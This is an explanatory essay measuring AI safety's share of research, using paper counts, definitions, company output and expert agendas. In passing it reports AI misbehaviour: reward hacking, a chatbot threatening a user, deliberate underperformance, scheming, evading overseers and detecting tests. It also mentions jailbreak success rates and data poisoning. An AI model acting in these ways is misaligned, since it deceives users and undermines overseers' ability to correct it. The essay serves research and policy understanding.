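# How much of computer science research should go to AI safety and robustness

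## What the dispute is about

AI safety is the branch of computer science concerned with preventing artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Computer scientists disagree about how much of their field's effort should go to it. Some believe that advanced AI could cause mass death or permanently escape human control, and they want research on preventing this to be among the field's top priorities. Others think that established engineering practice can make AI systems safe enough, or that other problems deserve the same people and money more. The disagreement is hard to follow without definitions, partly because the two sides often use the same words for different things.

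### Alignment and robustness

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) shows how this can fail with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example from a standard textbook. An engineer tells the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own dirt container. The best plan under that instruction is to collect the dirt, dump it on the floor and collect it again, indefinitely. The motor and code work, but the specification, the statement of what a system must and must not do, is wrong because it rewards collecting dirt when the owner wants a clean floor. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task.

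Products on the market have failed in related ways. Gros, Devanbu and Yu (2023), in *AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers*, mention a Bing chatbot that searched the web for a user's name and then threatened the user, social media algorithms that harm society by maximising clicks, and code generators that write buggy code when they are capable of writing correct code. The last example is the most instructive because making such a system more capable would not by itself fix the fault.

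Robustness is a system's ability to keep working under unfamiliar, noisy or hostile inputs. A speech recogniser trained only on clean recordings will do badly in a noisy room because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, report that such a recogniser is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions, which some of them had seen in their own work. The misplaced confidence is arguably worse than the errors, since a system that detected its own uncertainty could pass the recording to a person.

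A system can be safe or robust without being both. For example, a perfectly robust vacuum cleaner might dump out its dirt and collect it again in every house it entered.

### Two senses of "AI safety"

In the broad sense, AI safety is research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. It includes robustness, explainability (finding out why a system gave the answer it gave) and bias. In the narrow sense, it is research on misalignment, serious misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. This narrower research is motivated by concern about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or even extinction.

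Writers mix two meanings of "AI safety". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, describes the field as concerned with long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. It then illustrates that description with problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that deliberately set such scenarios aside.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a very wide definition of the field that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. This would include work on privacy, misinformation and the use of artists' work as training data without their consent. They suspect that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, yet the same researchers often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. They care about the definition because the boundary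 of a discipline affects what its members read, how funders and journals treat a project, and which experts politicians consult. The news outlet Semafor reported that the term had spread beyond existential risk to subjects such as bias, and that people in the field were divided over the change.

The definition of "safety research" matters a great deal in an argument about priorities. A computer scientist who counts every paper on robustness may say that the field already does plenty of safety research, while one who counts only work on loss of control may say that it does hardly any, even if the two agree on all the facts.

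### What a research share counts

A research share is the part of a field's effort that goes to a subject, counted in papers, money, people or computing power. The best-known figure comes from *The state of global AI research*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which counted papers on safety in the broad sense and put them at about 2% of AI research. ETO could find no authoritative definition of safety research, so it wrote its own and had analysts label articles with it over several rounds until the definition worked.

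Papers are easy to count because they are public, but a count gives a short workshop note the same weight as the result of five years' work, and it leaves out research that companies don't publish. The count also depends on where one looks. Gros and colleagues searched for works that cite the literature on long-term safety and found that about half were preprints or had no identified venue, so a search of conference proceedings would have missed them. They acknowledge that their method also misses relevant work, because much robustness research is motivated by safety but never cites that literature.

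Measuring research by spending includes both salaries and equipment, but the same sum pays for fewer people at a company than at a university. A headcount avoids that problem, but it is unclear how to count a researcher who spends one day a week on safety. Computing power matters because some experiments require very large models, and whoever allocates the machines decides which experiments are run.

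Safety's share of research depends on what is counted. If ten of a department's hundred researchers prove theorems about alignment, safety has 10% of the people, some other percentage of the papers, and almost none of the computing power. At a company that tests each large model heavily before release but publishes little about it, safety could have a large share of the computing power and a small share of the papers. The share also depends on whether it is measured against AI research or all of computer science, since 2% of AI research is a smaller percentage of computer science. Project labels are not always reliable either. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general capability progress as safety progress, which inflates safety's share however it is measured.

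### How safety entered the research agenda

Concern about machines that pursue the wrong goal is nearly as old as AI. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), lectured on the subject in December 1959, and *Science* printed a version the following May. The article is the oldest of the 44 works that Gros and colleagues treat as the foundations of long-term safety research.

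Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that person had not foreseen. The programs also worked faster than people could follow. Wiener wrote that people could in principle always criticise and correct a machine, but that the criticism might come too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner was bankrupted by unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the scoring differed from what the country really wanted. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine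 is the purpose which we really desire".

This is now called the alignment problem. Wiener demanded in general terms that human understanding of machines should keep pace with their performance, but he offered no research programme for the problem.

Almost fifty years later, the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the question. Its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel of leading researchers in 2008, and they met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the discussion. The panellists were sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested that scientists explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were.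 The panellists still saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise surprises. They also wanted work on privacy, on smooth handovers between automated and human control, and on defences against criminals or hostile governments who might use AI for their own ends.

So the leading researchers of 2009 could favour safety research without believing in the catastrophe. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later slide presentation, Selman recalled that they generally felt "no high urgency for immediate action", and that the warnings came from outside the field and sounded overblown. Five years later, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, also traced that long-running Stanford project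 back to the panel.

The change of mood became public in January 2015 with an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, listed more than 70 first signatories, and thousands of others signed later. The text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories recommended expanded research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter was mild, in that they did not say how much research they wanted or mention extinction. This probably helps explain why Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni all signed it, though they have since disagreed sharply about the danger.

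Russell, Dewey and Tegmark set out the detailed requests in the accompanying article. For the near term, they asked economists to forecast the effects of automation on jobs, and lawyers to work out who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. They gave computer scientists four tasks. Verification means proving that a system satisfies its formal requirements, and validity means checking that those requirements describe the right system. Security means keeping intruders from manipulating the system, and control means ensuring that people can still correct it after it has started to run.

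The difference between verification and validity is easiest to see in the form of the theorem that a verifier proves:

*If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.*

A system can still do harm even if such a theorem is true. The real environment may violate φ, or ψ may be the wrong requirement, as it was for the vacuum cleaner. Russell and colleagues point out that no proof can rule out a wrong ψ, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. They admire the progress in ordinary software verification, which has produced an operating-system kernel mathematically guaranteed not to crash. But a robot's designers know its surroundings only in part, and a robot that learns is even harder to verify.

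Their long-term list was for systems that might one day outperform people at most cognitive tasks. It included verifying programs that rewrite themselves, inferring human preferences from behaviour, building secure containers for systems that nobody yet trusts, and designing systems that do not resist being switched off. They compared the expense to home insurance, which households buy even though a fire is improbable, and argued that the chance of very capable AI likewise need only be non-negligible to justify a "modest investment". The comparison supports spending something but does not establish how much, because a sensible premium depends on the probability of a fire, the value of the house and what the policy would pay out, and for AI all three are in dispute.

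*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, appeared the next year. Amodei and colleagues considered only accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They thought that talk of superintelligence led to needless speculation and that researchers could discuss accidents productively without it. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, whose possible failures they sorted by what had gone wrong in the design.

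If the designer of a cleaning robot writes down the wrong objective, the robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (a negative side effect), or disable its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). The designer may instead know the right objective but find it too time-consuming to consult often. The robot should throw out stray sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to answer a question about every object (the problem of scalable oversight). Even with a correct objective, the learning can go wrong. The robot may put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out mopping strategies (a failure of safe exploration), or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distribution shift).

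Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments on these problems that a machine-learning group could begin at once. One was a set of simulated environments with many kinds of pitfall, so that a learning system could not pass by memorising a few. Another was a speech recogniser that learns from a standard dataset and still accurately estimates its own reliability on noisy or accented speech. Wiener's warning had by then become a list of ordinary research projects with measurable results. Amodei and colleagues also conceded that engineers could handle many current safety problems with ad hoc fixes, but they expected such fixes to become inadequate as systems became more autonomous. Much of the later argument is about whether they were right.

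### The positions, and where they part

Researchers who give catastrophic risk top priority hold that work must start well before the danger arrives, because the possible loss is so large and preparation is so slow. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), compares the danger to an asteroid due to strike in 2069, which nobody would ignore until 2068. A second group holds that safety mainly requires applying known methods, and it draws on system safety and assurance cases. System safety is the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. An assurance case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A third group thinks other problems deserve the effort more. Andrew Ng, whom Russell quotes to rebut, likened fear of superintelligence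 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Three questions divide the two camps. The first is whether the failures of AI systems differ in kind from ordinary software faults. If they do not, existing engineering can deal with most of them, and the field needs more diligence rather than a new branch of research. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), some methods of software safety engineering carry over to AI, but developers cannot rely on them alone. The two camps disagree about how much of the problem those methods cannot handle.

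Part of the dispute is about how seriously the field should take the risk of catastrophe. The answer depends on forecasts about systems that do not yet exist and on how much weight to give a small or unknown probability of an enormous loss.

Part of the dispute is whether the necessary research would happen even if no share of computer science research were set aside for it. A company that sells speech recognition has a strong commercial reason to make it work in a noisy room. It is less clear that the company has the same reason to study how a much more capable system might escape control. A computer scientist who takes that danger seriously may still doubt that more papers or more money would reduce it.

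## How much published research is on safety

In recent years, safety research has made up about 2 to 3% of all AI articles in English. At leading AI conferences, it made up 6 to 8% of the papers accepted in 2025 and 2026. The conference shares are larger even though those counts defined safety more narrowly, because the counts cover different sets of papers and, above all, different years.

### All AI articles in English

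ETO, the Georgetown group behind the 2% figure, covers the literature most broadly. Its database holds more than 280 million scholarly articles in all fields, according to ETO's *Documentation*. It counts safety articles only among AI articles with English titles and abstracts, so it misses work published only in Chinese. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update with data through 2023, reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. The number of safety articles published each year roughly quadrupled over that period, but AI research as a whole also grew.

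ETO's published rules for its broad definition of safety research cover robustness, explainability, bias, alignment, the monitoring of AI systems and the testing of systems in the setting where people will use them. They exclude moral arguments about what fairness means and most work on protecting privacy. Safety must also be a paper's main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of a paper on something else is not enough. The rules also exclude research agendas, so the article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark that helped to launch the field would ordinarily not qualify.

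Nobody could apply these rules by hand to more than a million articles, so ETO's staff wrote simple tests, many based on keywords, to predict the labels that analysts had given to a sample. They kept only tests with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74 of every 100 articles a test picked out were about safety. ETO used these tests to roughly label a much larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on those labels, checked it against articles it had held back, and ran it on the whole collection. The 74% minimum applies to each test, not to the finished classifier, which combines many of them. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes flags articles unrelated to safety and asks readers to treat all the numbers as estimates.

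The 2% figure is now somewhat old. ETO reports in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* that its public dashboard now covers 2019 to 2024, and the dashboard's country figures can be used to estimate a newer share. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. It also lists 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese author, 25% of the world total, which implies about 1.8 million AI articles. Safety's share is then about 3%. Because ETO rounds its percentages, the share could be anywhere from about 2.9% to 3.2%.

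Some of the rise from 2% to 3% is real growth, since the newer period drops 2018 and adds 2024. Some may come from rounding, since "about 2%" could mean 2.4%, or from improvements ETO made to its underlying data between the two editions.

In the same tables, safety articles make up 4.5% of the AI articles with an American author (11,829 of 261,681) and 1.5% of those with a Chinese author (6,772 of 459,932). The gap may be narrowing. Chinese safety output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, three times as fast as Chinese AI research in general, while American safety output grew by 66%.

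### Papers at the leading conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, which accept perhaps a quarter of submissions. In 2026, a small grant-funded project classified all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. It used a language model to sort each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety in roughly the narrow sense, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

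The model classified 9 of 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety research, or 0.3%. The share was 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. In 2026 it reached 8.3%, or 999 of 11,979 papers, with NeurIPS still to come. The project's compilers published their instructions to the model and its reasons for each label so anyone can dispute a decision, but they don't give an error rate in their write-up.

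Silva and Oduro (2026) did more checking in *Whose Safety?*. They mainly argue about whose harms the field treats as a safety matter, and to test their argument they collected 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of these conferences cover machine learning, general AI or language processing, and three cover ethics. They defined safety as work on "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They deliberately chose this narrow definition because AI companies use much the same one to decide which risks oblige them to act.

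They classified the papers in two stages. A cheap language model first sorted all the papers into four classes, with instructions to keep borderline papers as safety or ethics, which left 3,172 safety candidates. A second model then rechecked each candidate's abstract and classified safety as the primary goal, an equal goal or a side note. They dropped the papers where safety was a side note, leaving 2,182. The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of accepted papers) in 2020 to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Papers on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

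To check these labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family repeat both stages on samples. They report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.89 for the first decision, whether to keep a paper, but only 0.46 for the decision to drop side notes. The models gave the same answer 85% of the time on that second decision, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. About 77% of candidates passed that stage, and two raters who each passed 77% of papers at random would agree on about 65% of them.

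One of the researchers then read the abstracts to settle the disagreements. On the side-note decision, the researcher agreed with the original labels in 29 of 34 cases. On the first screen, the original labels were right in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper it should have dropped. Such errors are to be expected given the model's instructions, and the second stage exists to catch these papers. The procedure could not find papers that both models misjudged in the same way.

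Dropping the side notes lowers safety's share over the six years from 4.6% to 3.1%. Including them would put the 2025 share at around 8%. The trend is more certain than the level, because the share rises similarly in both cases.

The two conference counts agree closely for 2025, at 6.1% and 6.4%, but they are hardly independent. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS published 59% of the papers Silva and Oduro classified. Both teams also used nearly the same four classes and models from the same company. Their agreement suggests that the labelling is repeatable but doesn't show that it is accurate.

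The definitions may also exaggerate the growth. Silva and Oduro count work on a narrow vision model's resistance to hostile inputs as reliability research, but they count the same work on a language model as safety research. If a group switched from attacking image classifiers in 2020 to attacking chatbots in 2024, its work would therefore become safety research even though its basic interests had not changed. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, when much of machine learning was turning to language models, so that shift probably explains some of the rise.

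The share of safety papers linked to organisations devoted to safety has fallen. The three-conference project searched the papers' full texts for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 it could retrieve from 2026. The search probably missed some links, but most of the new safety papers seem to come from researchers outside the dedicated safety community.

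### Why narrower definitions give larger shares

In the same set of papers, a narrow definition of safety research cannot cover more papers than a broader one that includes it. The conference shares can exceed ETO's only because they are based on a different set of papers.

One difference between the estimates is the total number of papers each divides by. ETO's 1.85 million AI articles include a lot of applied work, and ETO estimates that about 10% of English-language AI research has a medical application. A paper on finding tumours in scans counts toward the total but usually not as safety research. The leading conferences favour general methods and, lately, language models, which are also the subject of most safety research in the narrow sense. A paper at one of these conferences is therefore more likely to be about safety than a paper in the wider literature.

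The difference in years matters more. ETO's figure is an average over six years, most of them before safety research began growing quickly, while the usual conference figures cover only the latest year. From 2019 to 2024, the period of ETO's newer data, 585 of the 31,566 papers at the three conferences were on safety, or 1.9%. This is lower than ETO's 3%, as one would expect from a narrower definition. For 2019 to 2023, the conference share is only 0.9%, less than half of ETO's older figure for roughly the same years.

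| Count | Definition | Years | Safety papers | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | broad | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 1.85 million | about 3% |
| Three conferences | narrow | 2019–2024 | 585 | 31,566 | 1.9% |
| Three conferences | narrow | 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| Three conferences | narrow | 2026, part | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| Silva and Oduro | narrow | 2020–2024 | 900 | 49,130 | 1.8% |
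| Silva and Oduro | narrow | 2025 | 1,282 | 20,160 | 6.4% |

Robustness is the largest body of work that some definitions of safety research include and others exclude. ETO would count a paper on making a speech recogniser work in a noisy room as safety research. Silva and Oduro would class it as reliability, partly because they did not want ordinary gains in reliability to be counted as progress on safety. Both would count a paper on stopping users from talking a chatbot out of its restrictions. Silva and Oduro also count interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, if it yields general insight into how models work, even when the research uses a toy model. They class explanations meant for the people affected by a model's decision as ethics.

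Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, defined safety much more broadly, including robustness, uncertainty estimation, formal verification and explainability. They wanted to know how much safety and ethics researchers work together. They first searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which they had compiled from surveys of the two fields. On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the safety terms caught 91% of the safety papers but also flagged 41% of the others. They therefore used a language model as a second filter to classify whether safety or ethics was a paper's main topic. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with it more than 90% of the time.

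This left 6,442 papers. Roytburg and Miller used the terms in each paper to classify 2,874 as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed. Safety made up 2.8% of the collection, or 3.4% if the mixed papers are included. That is about the same as Silva and Oduro's 3.1% for 2020 to 2025, despite the much wider definition. The totals again differ, because Roytburg and Miller included workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials, and did not yet have the NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025, the year when safety's share was highest.

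Two studies can report similar percentages of safety research but count very different papers. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety and found that their own first screen had put only 27% of them in that class. It had put 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning, often because the papers used a word such as "safe" or "conservative" in a technical sense, and the remaining 10% in ethics. The two teams agreed far more about ethics, where 81% of the papers matched. Their counts of safety research cover many of the same conferences but share only about 500 of these papers, more because the teams define safety differently than because either misapplied its definition.

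### What the safety papers study

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* identified clusters in the broad literature on topics including data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns), fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. All of these concern faults in systems that people already use. Most of the narrow literature also deals with today's models, even though worry about catastrophic risk motivates it.

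Three subjects make up 72% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted. Interpretability has 761 papers, or 35%. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find inputs that make it misbehave, has 422. Alignment training, which changes a model's behaviour by further training, has 398. The most common subjects in the three-conference project were interpretability and alignment training, followed by robustness to hostile inputs and red-teaming.

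Four other subjects relate most directly to catastrophe. Control research is about preventing harm even if a model is trying to evade its overseers. Research on scheming and deception examines whether a model might hide its real aims while appearing to comply. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, break into computer systems by itself, and biorisk research covers the help a model could give someone making biological weapons.

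| Subject | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | 398 | 457 |
| Robustness to hostile inputs | 127 | 298 |
| Safeguards | 124 | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 164 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 55 |
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Biorisk | 1 | 3 |
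| All safety papers | 2,182 | 2,328 |

Together the last four subjects account for 28 (1.3%) of Silva and Oduro's papers and 101 (4.3%) of those in the three-conference project, a share more than three times as large.

Part of the gap must come from the years covered. The three-conference project includes 2026, which supplied 43% of its safety papers, and its compilers report that work on dangerous-capability evaluation and scheming grew from almost nothing in recent years. The years are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Silva and Oduro's collection already contains the three conferences for 2020 to 2025. If both teams had labelled papers the same way, nearly all of the 73 extra papers would have to date from 2026. Some probably do. But Silva and Oduro also had separate categories for general tests of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and for third-party audits (13), which the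 other scheme lacked, and a test for dangerous behaviour could easily have ended up in one of them. The numbers are so small that changing a few dozen of the labels assigned by a language model is enough to triple the share.

The four subjects are a tiny part of the field by either count, with 0.04% of all the papers in Silva and Oduro's collection and 0.18% of those at the three conferences.

Silva and Oduro infer that the risks used to argue publicly for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. This is right about the four subjects but too strong for the peer-reviewed work as a whole. Many people study interpretability because they hope to detect a misaligned model by looking inside it, and scalable oversight is about supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. Such papers may bear on catastrophic risk without mentioning it, or they may have little to do with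 it, and readers often can't tell which from the abstract. The compilers of the three-conference project wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk but gave up because language models judged it badly and people disagreed.

Counts of conference papers also leave out much of the work on these subjects, which often appears only in preprints, company reports or blog posts. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of the field's output, has 29 entries on tests for these behaviours, with 7 on scheming, 13 on deception and 9 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception of any kind in six years of conferences.

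Safety research has become more practical as the field has grown, and it deals mainly with language models. Interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 56% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Attacks, defences, training methods and evaluations rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 18% to under 1%, although the 2020 share was only six of 34 papers.

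Little of the research at these conferences takes a system safety approach. Almost 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, usually a score on a standard test, and 38% examine a model's internal workings. Fewer than 1% use evidence from systems in use, and 0.4% contain an audit. Silva and Oduro also found that 11% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts.

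### Software engineering and the rest of computer science

These counts all cover AI research, but the dispute is about computer science as a whole. The best evidence on other branches is an older count by Gros and colleagues, which covers 2012 to March 2023 and so ends just before the sharp rise. They counted a paper if it cited anything on their list of 44 foundational works on long-term safety, even in passing.

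At the four main software engineering conferences, 4 of 7,744 papers (0.05%) counted as safety research, and one of those was a journal article the database had misfiled. The leading machine-learning conferences had 225 out of 24,731 (0.9%), and two general AI conferences had 87 out of 17,906 (0.5%). Computer vision had 17 out of 21,192. Programming-language research, which supplies many of the tools for proving software correct, had none out of 1,550.

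Gros and colleagues estimate that 33% of the papers at the same four conferences mentioned AI or machine learning in the title or abstract in 2022, up from 4% in 2012. Software engineers were using AI as a tool and testing it, but they rarely engaged with the literature on its long-term dangers. People who expect existing engineering to make AI safe could fairly reply that good work on testing and verification helps whether or not the engineers have read about superintelligence. The citation count shows that the two groups rarely cited each other up to 2023, but it doesn't measure how much of the engineers' work would turn out to be useful.

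### What the AI companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the companies that build the most capable models (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. The researchers collected papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text or images. They used a language model to help identify work on safety and reliability, which they defined broadly enough to include bias and false statements by chatbots.

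They found 383 such papers from the companies and 795 from the universities. The shares are less clear, because the totals in their table don't match the text. The table gives 2,157 papers on generative AI for the companies and 6,104 for the universities, which would put safety and reliability at 18% and 13%. These totals add up to 8,261, but the text gives 9,439, and the difference is exactly the 1,178 safety and reliability papers. If the table's totals leave those papers out, the shares are 15% and 12%. Either way, the companies' published share is somewhat higher than the universities'. Both are well above ETO's figure, in part because they are shares of generative AI papers alone.

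Strauss and colleagues also report that companies increasingly focus their research on alignment and pre-release testing, and that only universities still study ethics and bias. At the three main machine-learning conferences, company researchers often co-author safety papers that others lead. Google DeepMind has an author on 107 of the 2,328 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* is a smaller count that compares three companies. He collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used a language model to estimate, from each item's title alone, the probability that it was about safety rather than capabilities or something else. He then rounded each estimate to yes or no and fitted a trend line for each company. Safety's share appeared to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly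 at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. This surprised him because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

Finke's surprising result may come from where he looked. A reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment research website, which Finke had not searched, and he accepted that the analysis needed a second version. DeepMind freely publishes a great deal of scientific research that has little to do with language models, which makes its safety work look small by comparison. Finke also warned that a blog post and a paper are not comparable units. His uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly do, so the ranking would be weak even without these problems.

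The main difficulty is that companies choose what to publish, which better searching would not fix. They have commercial reasons to withhold methods that make their models more capable, and fewer reasons to hide safety work. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers work on safety and that everyone finishes one paper a year. If the company releases half of the safety papers and one in twenty of the others, the public sees 50 safety papers and 45 on everything else. Safety then makes up about 53% of the company's published papers, although it is only 10% of its research.

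Companies also do safety work that doesn't appear in published papers. Developers test their models before release, report some of the results in system cards, and keep other results internal. Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their count, and they add that companies are keeping more of their findings internal than they used to. A change in safety's share of a company's published research may therefore reflect only a change in what the company chooses to release. One of Finke's readers argued that the useful figure would be safety's share of all work on the most advanced language models, and that nobody can calculate it from public sources because so little of that work is public.

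## Money, staff and official research agendas

Governments, scientific societies and expert panels have published several lists of what AI researchers should work on. Most include safety, and some come with a request for more money, but few include a figure. The scientists who want a third of AI research budgets spent on safety are unusual in naming a share. Figures on grants, computing power and staff are much less complete than the counts of papers, and the best-known count of safety staff probably leaves out most of the people who write safety papers.

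### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers, officials and company employees from 11 countries to agree on priorities for safety research. A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted a text based on earlier agendas by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and others. The participants revised it over several rounds and published the points of broad agreement as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

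They divided the research into three areas. Risk assessment means measuring how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when necessary. For a chatbot that might help someone make a weapon, assessment would mean measuring how much help it gives, development might include removing the relevant texts from its training data, and control would mean monitoring its conversations for attempts to get that help.

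These areas are stages in the life of a system, and the participants did not rank them. They limited the agenda to technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, and left out policy research. They wanted "accelerated investment in research" because existing science does not cover all the risks, but they did not specify an amount.

A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update by Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure for failures and misuse that nobody managed to prevent. They also picked out three problems that had become more pressing over the year:

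- People were misusing AI more often, especially for cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent.
- Models that anyone can download and modify were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.
- Some models could tell when they were being tested, and developers were using AI to supervise other AI.

The update is more selective than the original but still rules out very little. It lists several research priorities in each of seven policy areas, from biological weapons to mental health. A funder with a fixed budget can use it to find projects worth considering, but not to decide which ones to drop.

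Casper and colleagues also wrote that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts, and called for more public and private funding. But they acknowledged that a lack of research is not always the problem. They wrote that the science of preventing child sexual abuse material is comparatively mature and that the main difficulty is getting companies to adopt it. They also said that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better ones will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. People who think safety is mainly a matter of engineering and process make a similar argument.

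The participants came to Singapore for a conference on AI safety, and many of them work on it for a living. Their agreement is good evidence of what safety specialists consider important, but weak evidence of how much computer scientists in general would give up for AI safety.

### Other expert reports

The Singapore participants meant their agenda to complement the International AI Safety Report, a review, chaired by Bengio, of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Singer and Munga (2026) describe its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. The report is meant to inform decisions, not to recommend a budget. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) stated in *Second Key Update*, an instalment published shortly before that edition, that neither the report nor its expert panel endorses any particular policy.

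They did report findings that a funder could use. Attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's defences about half the time, although the success rate had been falling. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model misbehave in response to particular phrases. There was also little evidence about how well safeguards work in real use. These findings suggest where more research would help, but they do not establish how much to fund or what it should replace.

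AAAI, whose 2009 panel had been sceptical about loss of control, published a much broader review in March 2025. The new 24-member panel included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman from the earlier one. AAAI (2025) has a chapter on each of 17 topics, including reasoning, robotics, hardware and sustainability. Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University led the chapter on ethics and safety. They considered the risks more urgent than before and thought the field lacked the technical and regulatory means to deal with them. They requested no particular share of research for safety, but asked whether academics need much larger computing budgets, since companies now build the leading models.

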